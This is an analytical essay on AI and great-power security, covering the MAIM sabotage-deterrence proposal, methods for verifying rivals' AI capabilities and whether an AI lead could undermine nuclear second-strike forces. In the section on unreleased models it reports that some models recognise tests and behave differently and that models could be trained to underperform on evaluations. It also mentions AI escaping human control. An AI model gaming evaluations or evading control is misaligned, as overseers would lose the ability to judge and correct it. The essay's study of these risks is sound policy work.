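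A third country, C, could upset this result. If A closed its borders to protect itself from B, a disease that C released in A would be less likely to spread back to C, so C might feel safer using a biological weapon. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that a defence that calms one rival can make another more dangerous.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. In that worst case, states must spend heavily to deter each other, and any wars they fight are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and less destructive. In this model, AI that moved the balance only part of the way towards defence could leave states worse off. That conclusion would not apply to biological weapons if a quick attack could start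 a pandemic.

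## Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage

The most advanced AI systems come from huge data centres that are hard to hide or defend. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) think this weakness could help keep the peace. In March 2025 the three Americans proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects.

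Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about a state that hands all its AI research over to AI systems. Each generation of systems would design the next, so a lead of a few months could grow into a decisive strategic advantage. The leader might promise to use its power peacefully, but its rivals could not hold it to the promise. If the leader lost control of its AI, its rivals would be in danger too. They would therefore have a strong motive for preventive attack, as Germany had before 1914 as Russia grew stronger.

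A government would probably begin by spying on the project. It might then covertly sabotage the work, for example by corrupting a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. If the rival carried on, the government could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, follow them with missile strikes, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to back down.

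*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes ways to keep the threat limited. Governments would discuss which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would accept inspections of their data centres and avoid fortifying a project so heavily that rivals saw this as a drastic escalation. The AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

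### A forecast and a piece of advice

MAIM is both a prediction about what states will do and advice about what they should do. In their TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that MAIM will become the default and explain what the United States "must make clear" for it to work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper blurs the two. A defender of MAIM, commenting below their essay, agreed that the paper could have been clearer.

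According to this defender, the forecast is that states can watch and cripple any large AI project, and will have good reason to if a rival gets far ahead. The advice is to keep projects exposed even after it becomes possible to hide or protect them. Someone could accept the forecast and reject the advice, because a government that expects sabotage might well decide to put its data centres underground.

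### Stopping a project instead of punishing an attack

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. This table draws largely on Wildeford and Delaney's comparison.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems likely to bring dominance |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Stops or delays the project |
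| How clear the warning is | Radars and satellites can detect incoming missiles | Progress is gradual and partly hidden |
| Chance that the response works | Very high if enough warheads survive | Uncertain, and the rival can rebuild |
| Risk of losing control | A warhead cannot launch itself | An AI system might escape human control |
| Shared understanding | Both superpowers knew that an attack could bring retaliation | Governments have not agreed that AI projects justify attacks |

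Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Strictly, it is preventive rather than pre-emptive, because the rival need not be about to attack anyone. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. The superpowers were safer when neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both being able to strike first.

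Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. MAIM also needs to work only for some years, until governments can check each other's projects more reliably. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM is a poor copy of nuclear deterrence, but if the two work so differently, the long nuclear peace is little evidence that MAIM would succeed.

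### Would sabotage stop a project?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would succeed, because the owners could rebuild a damaged data centre, move the work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. David Abecassis makes a similar case in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them down.

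Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that a company could otherwise spend on getting ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) supports their claim about security, reporting that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level scale whose top level can stop a determined, well-resourced state.

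Both sides could be right, because a project can be easy to damage and still hard to stop. Suppose a project is a year from success and each attack sets it back three months. A rival would have to attack every three months just to keep it a year away, and the owners would learn from each attack. Delaney suggests a subtler kind of sabotage. If China inserted hidden flaws into American AI systems, or merely claimed to have, the United States might be afraid to use them militarily.

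### Would a nuclear power carry out the threat?

A state that can sabotage a rival's AI project may not dare to. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on another country's companies as outrageous.

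Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes will change as the danger becomes clear, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that a bid for total dominance is a kind of aggression, so sabotage would be self-defence. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it.

Their argument about ambiguous threats is less helpful to their case. They observe that nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what would provoke nuclear retaliation. This shows that a vague threat can deter. But if a vague American threat protects the power grid, it may also protect American data centres, and so deter the sabotage MAIM depends on.

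A government is also least likely to order the attacks that are most likely to stop a rival's project. Delaney's list of possible attacks ranges from cyberattacks, which are already common, to a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse could set back AI development by years.

### How early must the line be?

The original proposal did not define precisely which projects states should attack. Hendrycks later gave the example of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis thinks waiting until then would be far too late. Once AI systems can do all the research, a rival may have very little time to notice and respond before the project gives its owner a decisive advantage.

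A state could also approach the threshold for sabotage gradually. AI might do a tenth of the research, then a third, then nearly all of it, and no single step would seem worth a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the heavy use of AI in engineering may already be an early stage of this. A rival would also have to follow progress inside foreign laboratories, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) calls harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

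Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack a dangerous project if it needs inspections to find out whether the project is dangerous. To get the inspections, the state might have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or other industries, and most governments would resist that as blackmail.

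Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. If the gap turns out to be shorter, governments could use inspections to enforce an earlier limit. Hendrycks and Khoja also think minor sabotage could itself show a rival where the limit is.

Abecassis would start much earlier, with limits on making advanced chips or on how many a country gathers in one place. These limits seem easier to monitor, because rivals can see a chip factory more easily than they can judge an AI system's abilities. But governments would have to give up some useful AI as well as the dangerous kind, and they seem less likely to agree because they would have to act before the danger was obvious.

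### Rivals with little to lose

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised another problem in 2025. The threat of sabotage may give a state little reason to stop its AI project, because it would lose the project either way.

Suppose success is worth *V*, and sabotage stops the project with probability *p*. If sabotage leaves the state worse off by *C* than if it had never tried, trying is worthwhile when

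(1 − *p*)*V* > *pC*.

If *C* is zero, the state should try unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, *C* must be more than a ninth of *V* to deter the state. The money wasted on the project counts towards *C*, so the RAND paper overstates the point a little. But if *V* is the value of dominating the world, wasted money will not be enough to deter the state, and rivals would have to threaten wider punishment. Abecassis warns that this would make the policy much more dangerous.

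Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM could be useful even against a state that refused to stop. Protecting the project would cost money and slow it down, and the threat might steer the state towards less risky methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

The RAND paper also warns of escalation. If each side expected to attack before the other's project succeeded, both would examine every sign of progress for danger, and a mistake could start a war. The paper calls this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence is dangerous with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least tries to make sabotage more predictable. Their reply is convincing if leaders already see a rival's AI as a threat to their survival, but if they don't, a public doctrine of sabotage could persuade them that it is one.

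Threatening to retaliate against a rival's data centres may not deter it from sabotaging the leader in AI, because a state that is losing the race may welcome mutual damage. Suppose the leader is 12 months from superintelligence and its rival is 24 months away. If an exchange of attacks delays the leader by 18 months and the rival by 6, both are now 30 months away. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. The rival's willingness to make such a trade makes sabotage more likely, as MAIM predicts, but it also means that the leader must threaten something worse than retaliation in kind.

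### Protect, threaten or reassure

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller describes three ways to avert such attacks. A state can protect its AI industry by hiding or fortifying important sites and keeping spare capacity elsewhere. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they are expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected.

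A state can also threaten to retaliate. This should work best against large attacks, such as a missile bombardment, which nobody could launch at the United States anonymously. It is less useful against a small cyberattack if the victim cannot trace it or if the damage does not justify a dangerous response.

The third approach is to reassure the rival that it can live with the situation. The leader might share some technology, reveal more about its projects, or deliberately leave them vulnerable. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a warning, because its leaders started a disastrous war when they thought the alternative was worse. China's leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected to lose the AI race decisively.

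These approaches can undermine each other. A state can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's fear but improve its ability to attack. Forces built for retaliation can look like forces built for a first strike, an example of the security dilemma. Mueller sees fewer drawbacks in backup capacity and better ways to trace attacks, since neither threatens anybody. He also advises the leader not to exaggerate what AI will do for its military power. That is difficult for the United States because its AI companies attract investment by making big claims about the technology.

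### Where the idea stood in late 2026

Later work at RAND moved further from threats of sabotage. In 2026 Mazarr proposed that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other's projects closely, avoid falling far behind, and prepare to withstand attacks. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that would justify a war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first, drawing on how the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry.

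Governments have given little public sign of adopting MAIM. Mazarr wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in its terms, and in October Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear Chinese effort to race to superintelligence. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky 2026) reports that China's minister of state security had just called American AI a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure, but that complaint is far from a threat to sabotage American AI.

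Delaney has tried to quantify the forecast. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay the American project by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of all three. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten would give 15 per cent.

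These numbers depend partly on questions of fact. Engineers can study how quickly a company could replace a data centre, and intelligence agencies can test how much they learn about foreign projects. Researchers may also find out how much automated research speeds up progress, though perhaps only once that research is under way. The numbers also depend on judgements about how people would act under extreme pressure, such as whether a Chinese leader would risk nuclear war to stop an American project, or whether an American president would give one up under attack.

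## Whether rivals can see each other's AI capabilities

In 1961 American satellites settled the argument about Soviet missiles by photographing the places where missiles might be. Photographs reveal less about a rival's AI. A government can count a rival's chips and find its large data centres fairly well, but it has more trouble learning what those data centres compute, which algorithms the rival has discovered, how capable its unreleased models are, and what its leaders intend to do with them.

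### Missing a breakthrough or imagining one

MAIM relies on governments judging foreign AI projects correctly. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that they are likely to make two kinds of mistake. A government might miss a real breakthrough and then face a superintelligent rival. It might also wrongly conclude that a rival has made one, attack, and start a war. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and American officials mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

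Reducing the number of missed threats tends to increase the number of false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose 10 out of 200 suspicious projects are real bids for dominance, and analysts raise the alarm over 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the 190 harmless projects. They catch 9 real bids but also raise 19 false alarms, so about two alarms in three are false. If they wait for stronger evidence, they might raise only 2 false alarms but miss 4 of the 10 real bids.

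Arnold thinks chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress, because a better algorithm can do more with the same hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its leading American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too short for spies to follow, and in many laboratories at once. Spying to monitor a laboratory also looks much like spying to steal its work, so a government that catches the spies may assume the worst.

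Hendrycks and Khoja answer this as they answered the warning about escalation, by arguing that the danger comes from the race itself and that inspections would reduce it. A frightened government might indeed attack on bad evidence even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But false alarms also weaken the deterrent, because a state has less reason to hold back if it expects rivals to sabotage its harmless projects by mistake.

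### Counting chips and finding buildings

Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes the essential lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore suggests that monitors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Chips already in use would be harder to track, because their owners would have to declare them and someone would have to look for any they left out.

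Using public records, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could leave only about a million unaccounted for. But Epoch AI identified the buildings for just 15 per cent of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites.

Satellites can help find the rest. A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, uses about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

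Electricity records have similar limits. Steady power use day and night distinguishes a data centre from most offices, but not from cold stores or cryptocurrency mines. A foreign government would also need the local power company to share the records, or would have to steal them.

A million missing chips in one place would use about 1,000 megawatts and be very hard to hide. If they were spread over a hundred sites, each site would use about 10 megawatts, close to the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner could hide sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A state might also put sites under the sea, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously studied whether rivals could detect them.

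Small sites matter more if developers can train one model across many of them without losing much efficiency. They also matter more as algorithms improve, because a dangerous model then needs fewer chips. Counting chips is therefore likely to become less informative over time, even if the counts become more accurate.

### Finding out what the chips did

A rival that has found a data centre may still not know whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, doubt that spies and hackers could reliably follow everything a foreign data centre computes. They think the owner would have to cooperate.

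Inspectors could begin by working out how much computing a site could have done and asking the owner to declare every large job. They would then rerun a sample of the jobs to check that the results matched and that each had needed as much computing as the owner claimed. A site with 10,000 chips can supply 900,000 chip-days of computing over 90 days. If accurate declarations cover 870,000 of those, secret jobs can have used at most 30,000 in total.

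The trouble is that rerunning a job normally requires the owner's code and data, which a rival would love to have. Harack and colleagues suggest a way to check them without handing them over:

1. Devices on the data centre's network record a short fingerprint of all the data that passes through. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, but the owner cannot later substitute different data without the change showing.
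2. When inspectors question a job, the owner sends the original data, encrypted, to a separate data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprint and test whether the job obeyed the rules.
4. The inspectors receive only the result of the test.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed equipment for the first step. It splits the light in optical cables to copy the traffic, and neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. It also has to block leaks such as messages hidden in the timing of the data. They estimated that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. A working system would also need the shared data centre, and each government would have to believe that the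 other could not break into it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. This processor would combine its records with those of other chips and sign a statement with a secret key. The statement might confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed computing limit without revealing how much computing it used. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase the key and could disable the chip. The device resembles the sensor that American inspectors used at the Soviet missile factory.

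Each government would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and that the device could lock if the processors gave different results. Inspectors would also pick finished devices at random and examine them closely. If they examined one in every 1,000, their chance of picking at least one of *n* altered devices would be 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is 63 per cent for 1,000 altered devices but less than 10 per cent for 100. Random checks are therefore better at catching a large secret training run, which would need many altered devices, than at preventing the theft of a finished model, which may need only one.

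None of this equipment would detect a new algorithm before anyone used it, but human sources might. An agreement could protect employees who report violations, let inspectors interview staff, and keep track of where leading researchers work. Governments could set up these measures quickly, but Harack and colleagues would not rely on them alone. A small secret site has few employees who might talk, and a government may suspect that a foreign inspector or a helpful employee is a spy.

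| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | What a rival could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Large data centres | In use | The location of targets |
| Chip accounting | Who owns the chips, and sometimes where they are | Works partly from public records; full tracking needs access to factories | A fuller list of targets |
| Fingerprints and a shared data centre | Whether a job obeyed the rules | Network devices might take months; a full system would take years | Code and models, if security failed |
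| Tamper-resistant hardware | The size and some features of a training run | Probably several years away | A hidden flaw that lets a rival spy on chips or disable them |
| Inspectors and whistle-blowers | Undeclared sites, algorithms and plans | Could start quickly | Trade secrets and weak points in security |

In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Part of that work is still basic research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, found that researchers had not yet examined many of the practical questions in detail.

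### What unreleased models can do

Anyone can test a model that a company sells, but the leading companies also have stronger models that they keep private or, as with Claude Mythos Preview, share only with selected organisations. Everyone else has to rely on the company's own reports about these models or on evaluators to whom the company gives access.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment. It concluded that AI probably caused most of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress.

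Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could not check much of its reasoning. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe the missing evidence in general terms. The details most likely to convince a rival would also help it catch up, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. A Chinese official would have to trust both an American company and the American evaluators it had chosen to admit.

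A company's public statements can also leave out what matters most to a rival. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but did not show how close the company was to a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

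Even an evaluator with full access may misjudge a model. Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently. According to PulseAugur, METR worried in a review of Claude Opus 4.6 that this could weaken assessments of whether the model was safe. A developer might also deliberately train a model to do badly on tests, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. Tests are therefore much better at alarming a rival than at reassuring it, because a model that passes a hard test clearly has the ability being tested, while one that fails may have it too.

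Nuclear inspectors had an easier task. They could rely on physical measurements, such as the neutrons coming from a warhead, which experts on both sides could check, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of AI models, but their methods can't yet settle a dispute about what a model might do.

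### Civilian or military

A government that knew exactly what a rival's model could do might still not know how the rival intended to use it. The same system can search for software flaws to repair or exploit. Petrie and colleagues concede that no device inside the data centre could reveal which use the owner intended.

In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost the same, and both are so widespread that inspectors would see far more than they came to check. Inspecting a country's most important AI systems might reveal how its army plans and how its companies make money, whereas a visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about its tanks or aircraft.

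AI may also make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew doesn't need cabins or life-support systems, so it could look much like a cargo ship with automatic navigation.

Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form a cartel that keeps military AI recognisable. Members might run military AI on separate hardware and isolated networks, or give it a digital mark that inspectors could check. They note that in the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s the superpowers had put the missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets still stood above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart.

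Marks could reduce confusion about weapons that governments are willing to declare, but an unmarked system could still be harmful. Vaynman and Volpe say that their cartel would work only if nobody could gain a large, lasting advantage by cheating or by being first to build AI that matches people at most work. MAIM's supporters worry about a race in which someone could gain such an advantage.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about inspecting data centres, because they think computers can check secret code without revealing it to the inspectors. The disagreement depends largely on whether such systems could withstand attack by a determined government, and nobody has yet shown that they could. The two sides are closer on weapons that use AI, because Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of these, even after five years of effort.

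### Spies and imitators

Governments may already know more about foreign AI than official reports suggest. Most American AI companies have weak security, so Chinese intelligence may have seen material that Anthropic would not let METR publish. If spies stole a complete model, their government could test it as thoroughly as its owner could. American agencies probably have a harder job in China, where the leading companies work closely with the state. But Chinese companies publish many of their models, so anyone can examine them.

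If two countries' laboratories regularly match each other's results within months, each government can also estimate the other's capabilities by asking its own researchers what they expect to achieve soon. Vaynman and Volpe also expect companies to keep announcing their breakthroughs, because they need customers and investors. This should make a very large secret lead less likely. Such evidence would not help much against a company that stopped releasing its best models and used them for research, since rivals would have nothing to copy.

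A government can't easily use evidence from spies to reassure the public or its allies without exposing the source, and a rival may plant false information. American companies also have good reasons to fix the security weaknesses that spies exploit, because criminals could use them too. If they succeed, Chinese leaders will know less about American AI just as it becomes more powerful, unless the two governments have agreed on another way for China to observe it.

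## Whether a power that falls behind in AI could still retaliate

A government that can't tell how far ahead its rival is may still be safe if the rival fears its retaliation. The superpowers were safe in this way because their nuclear forces could survive a first strike. A rival with much better AI might find and destroy those forces, or shoot down whatever they launched. It might also use AI alone to overpower a weaker state, which would then need some other way to retaliate.

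### Finding every weapon at once

James Fearon, whose model of preventive war helps to explain 1914, thinks nuclear deterrence would survive one country's lead in AI. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that to escape retaliation the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed practically every enemy weapon or an almost perfect defence. If AI could break into the network that carries launch orders, he writes, the target could cut that network off from all others. If AI made a perfect missile shield possible, the target could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, perhaps by the routes that drug traffickers use. If AI could also detect all smuggling, Fearon writes, "That would really be something." The only threat he can't answer is AI that controls leaders' minds, and he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among anyone's top five problems.

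Part of his argument rests on limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, a rival's AI can't predict the choice because it lacks the information. A submarine captain could choose a course the same way. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, a large country could move its missile submarines to a lake such as Superior or Baikal, where enemy ships couldn't hunt them.

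Suppose an attacker has to destroy 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each. Its chance of destroying all of them is about one in three (0.99^110 ≈ 0.33). In practice the chances would not be independent, because one wrong assumption about decoys could cause many of the attacks to fail together. Nobody could measure such errors beforehand, because the attacker can't rehearse against the real targets without starting the war.

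Fearon uses North Korea to show what a modest arsenal can do. It has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely, and American pressure has not stopped it from building more. If America's far larger economy is of so little use against North Korea today, he sees no reason why the extra wealth AI might bring would be more useful.

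### Submarines, lorries, launch orders and shields

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, two specialists in technology and national security, assessed each part of a nuclear force in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. They thought AI could help an attacker against every part but would not clearly defeat any of them.

Missile submarines are the hardest to find because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that submarines sometimes collide. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that look for wakes. In response, their owner could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. In *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Sanchez (2026) examined the main detection technologies, including quantum sensors, space-based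 sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI processing of sound from passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, improved detection, and Sanchez found the gain incremental. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) judged that new technologies are more likely to protect these submarines than to endanger them for long. Neither study can rule out a detection method that AI might later invent.

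Mobile launchers, the lorries that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, look more vulnerable. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. An attacker that knew only a launcher's approximate position could bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, and AI would reduce the number needed by narrowing the area. But the defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require good AI, such as netting over roads, dummy lorries and faster driving.

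An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if Britain has been destroyed. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to help the attacker, and the hardest to judge. The attacker would have to develop its malware on a model of a secret network, because testing it on the real one could look like the start of a war. Even a successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation, though that could give the attacker time to hunt for the remaining weapons.

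Missile defence has to work extremely well to be worth trusting. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If one such submarine escaped and the defence stopped 99 per cent of its warheads, two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be 13 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 200, the defence would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent. The warheads would also travel among decoys, which cost much less than interceptors.

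Strategists disagree about whether destroying only part of an enemy's arsenal would matter. Those in the tradition of mutual assured destruction think destroying even 90 per cent of it achieves very little. Supporters of "damage limitation", which Winter-Levy says has long been American policy, see a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If they are right, AI could give the leading power an advantage in a crisis long before it made a disarming strike possible.

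### The case for the attacker

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been possible but too expensive. If a new missile costs $1 million and an interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defence loses an arms race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while a rival without good AI still paid $1 million per missile, the defence would win. Building more silos and launchers would no longer protect the weaker state, because each might cost more than the leader spent to defeat it.

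The leading power would use its savings to build several systems together. Radar and laser satellites would look for submarines and launchers, underwater drones would follow the submarines, and interceptors in orbit would stop missiles launched by any forces that survived the first strike. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says an attack without warning in peacetime would be the most feasible, because launchers are in their garages, bombers are on their airfields and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from close to the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, before the target's leaders could decide what to do. More accurate weapons could also be less powerful, so Pimpale thinks such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and the attacker's leaders might be more willing to order it.

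The economic argument is weaker than it first appears. Pimpale expects AI to reduce military costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but that would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile. The $100,000 interceptor needs a hundredfold reduction. Pimpale's evidence comes from two American rocket companies, where research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, the rockets would become two to three times cheaper. A larger reduction would require AI to cut the cost of parts and production too. Pimpale thinks it could, because testing and design make up most of the price of many components. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

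The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 orbital interceptors, because they circle the whole Earth and most are in the wrong place when a missile takes off. If that ratio holds, the 100,000 interceptors that Pimpale imagines could stop about 60 such missiles fired together from one area. That might be enough if a first strike had already destroyed nearly all of the enemy's missiles, but not if many had survived.

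According to the essay, a first strike or a missile shield probably wouldn't be enough alone to prevent retaliation, but the two together plausibly would be. The essay also argues that the outcome would depend on the target. China would probably be safe, because its own AI industry would let it keep improving its forces. Russia has a huge arsenal but little AI, so the leading powers might outgrow it until it collapsed, much as economic pressure contributed to the Soviet collapse. Small nuclear powers have fewer weapons and depend more on others, so they would be the easiest to disarm or coerce. The essay argues that nuclear weapons give a state time to develop its own AI, and that a state that can't do so will eventually lose its independence anyway.

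Both sides accept that a defender could respond to each new threat, but they disagree about whether a large lead in AI would let the attacker build new forces faster than the defender could adapt. Fearon expects factories, armies and bureaucracies to slow the leader down, whereas Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead could be ready to disarm its rival in two to five years. Winter-Levy also considers relative speed the critical question, and concedes that very fast progress could create dangerous "windows of vulnerability".

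The defender has the advantage as long as the attacker must build things that others can see. A government that noticed thousands of new satellites could keep more submarines at sea within months, and Pimpale admits that the ability to retaliate is usually easier to maintain than a defence. A breakthrough in analysing data that the attacker already collects is more dangerous, because nothing visible would change and the defender might not know that it had to hide its launchers better.

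### What nuclear weapons would not protect

A country's surviving nuclear weapons deter an invasion of its own territory much better than they protect its influence abroad. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States did not have enough at stake to risk a nuclear war. If China won the AI race, the United States could probably still deter an attack on its own territory, but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The country with the best AI might start more proxy wars and win most of them.

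Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, which may go to whichever side will accept more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can therefore hold out over something vital to it, but the stronger state may be able to take many smaller things. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that it might take them one at a time, so that no single loss seemed worth a nuclear war. But the stronger state would have to guess the weaker one's limit, and political leaders sometimes react violently to minor provocations.

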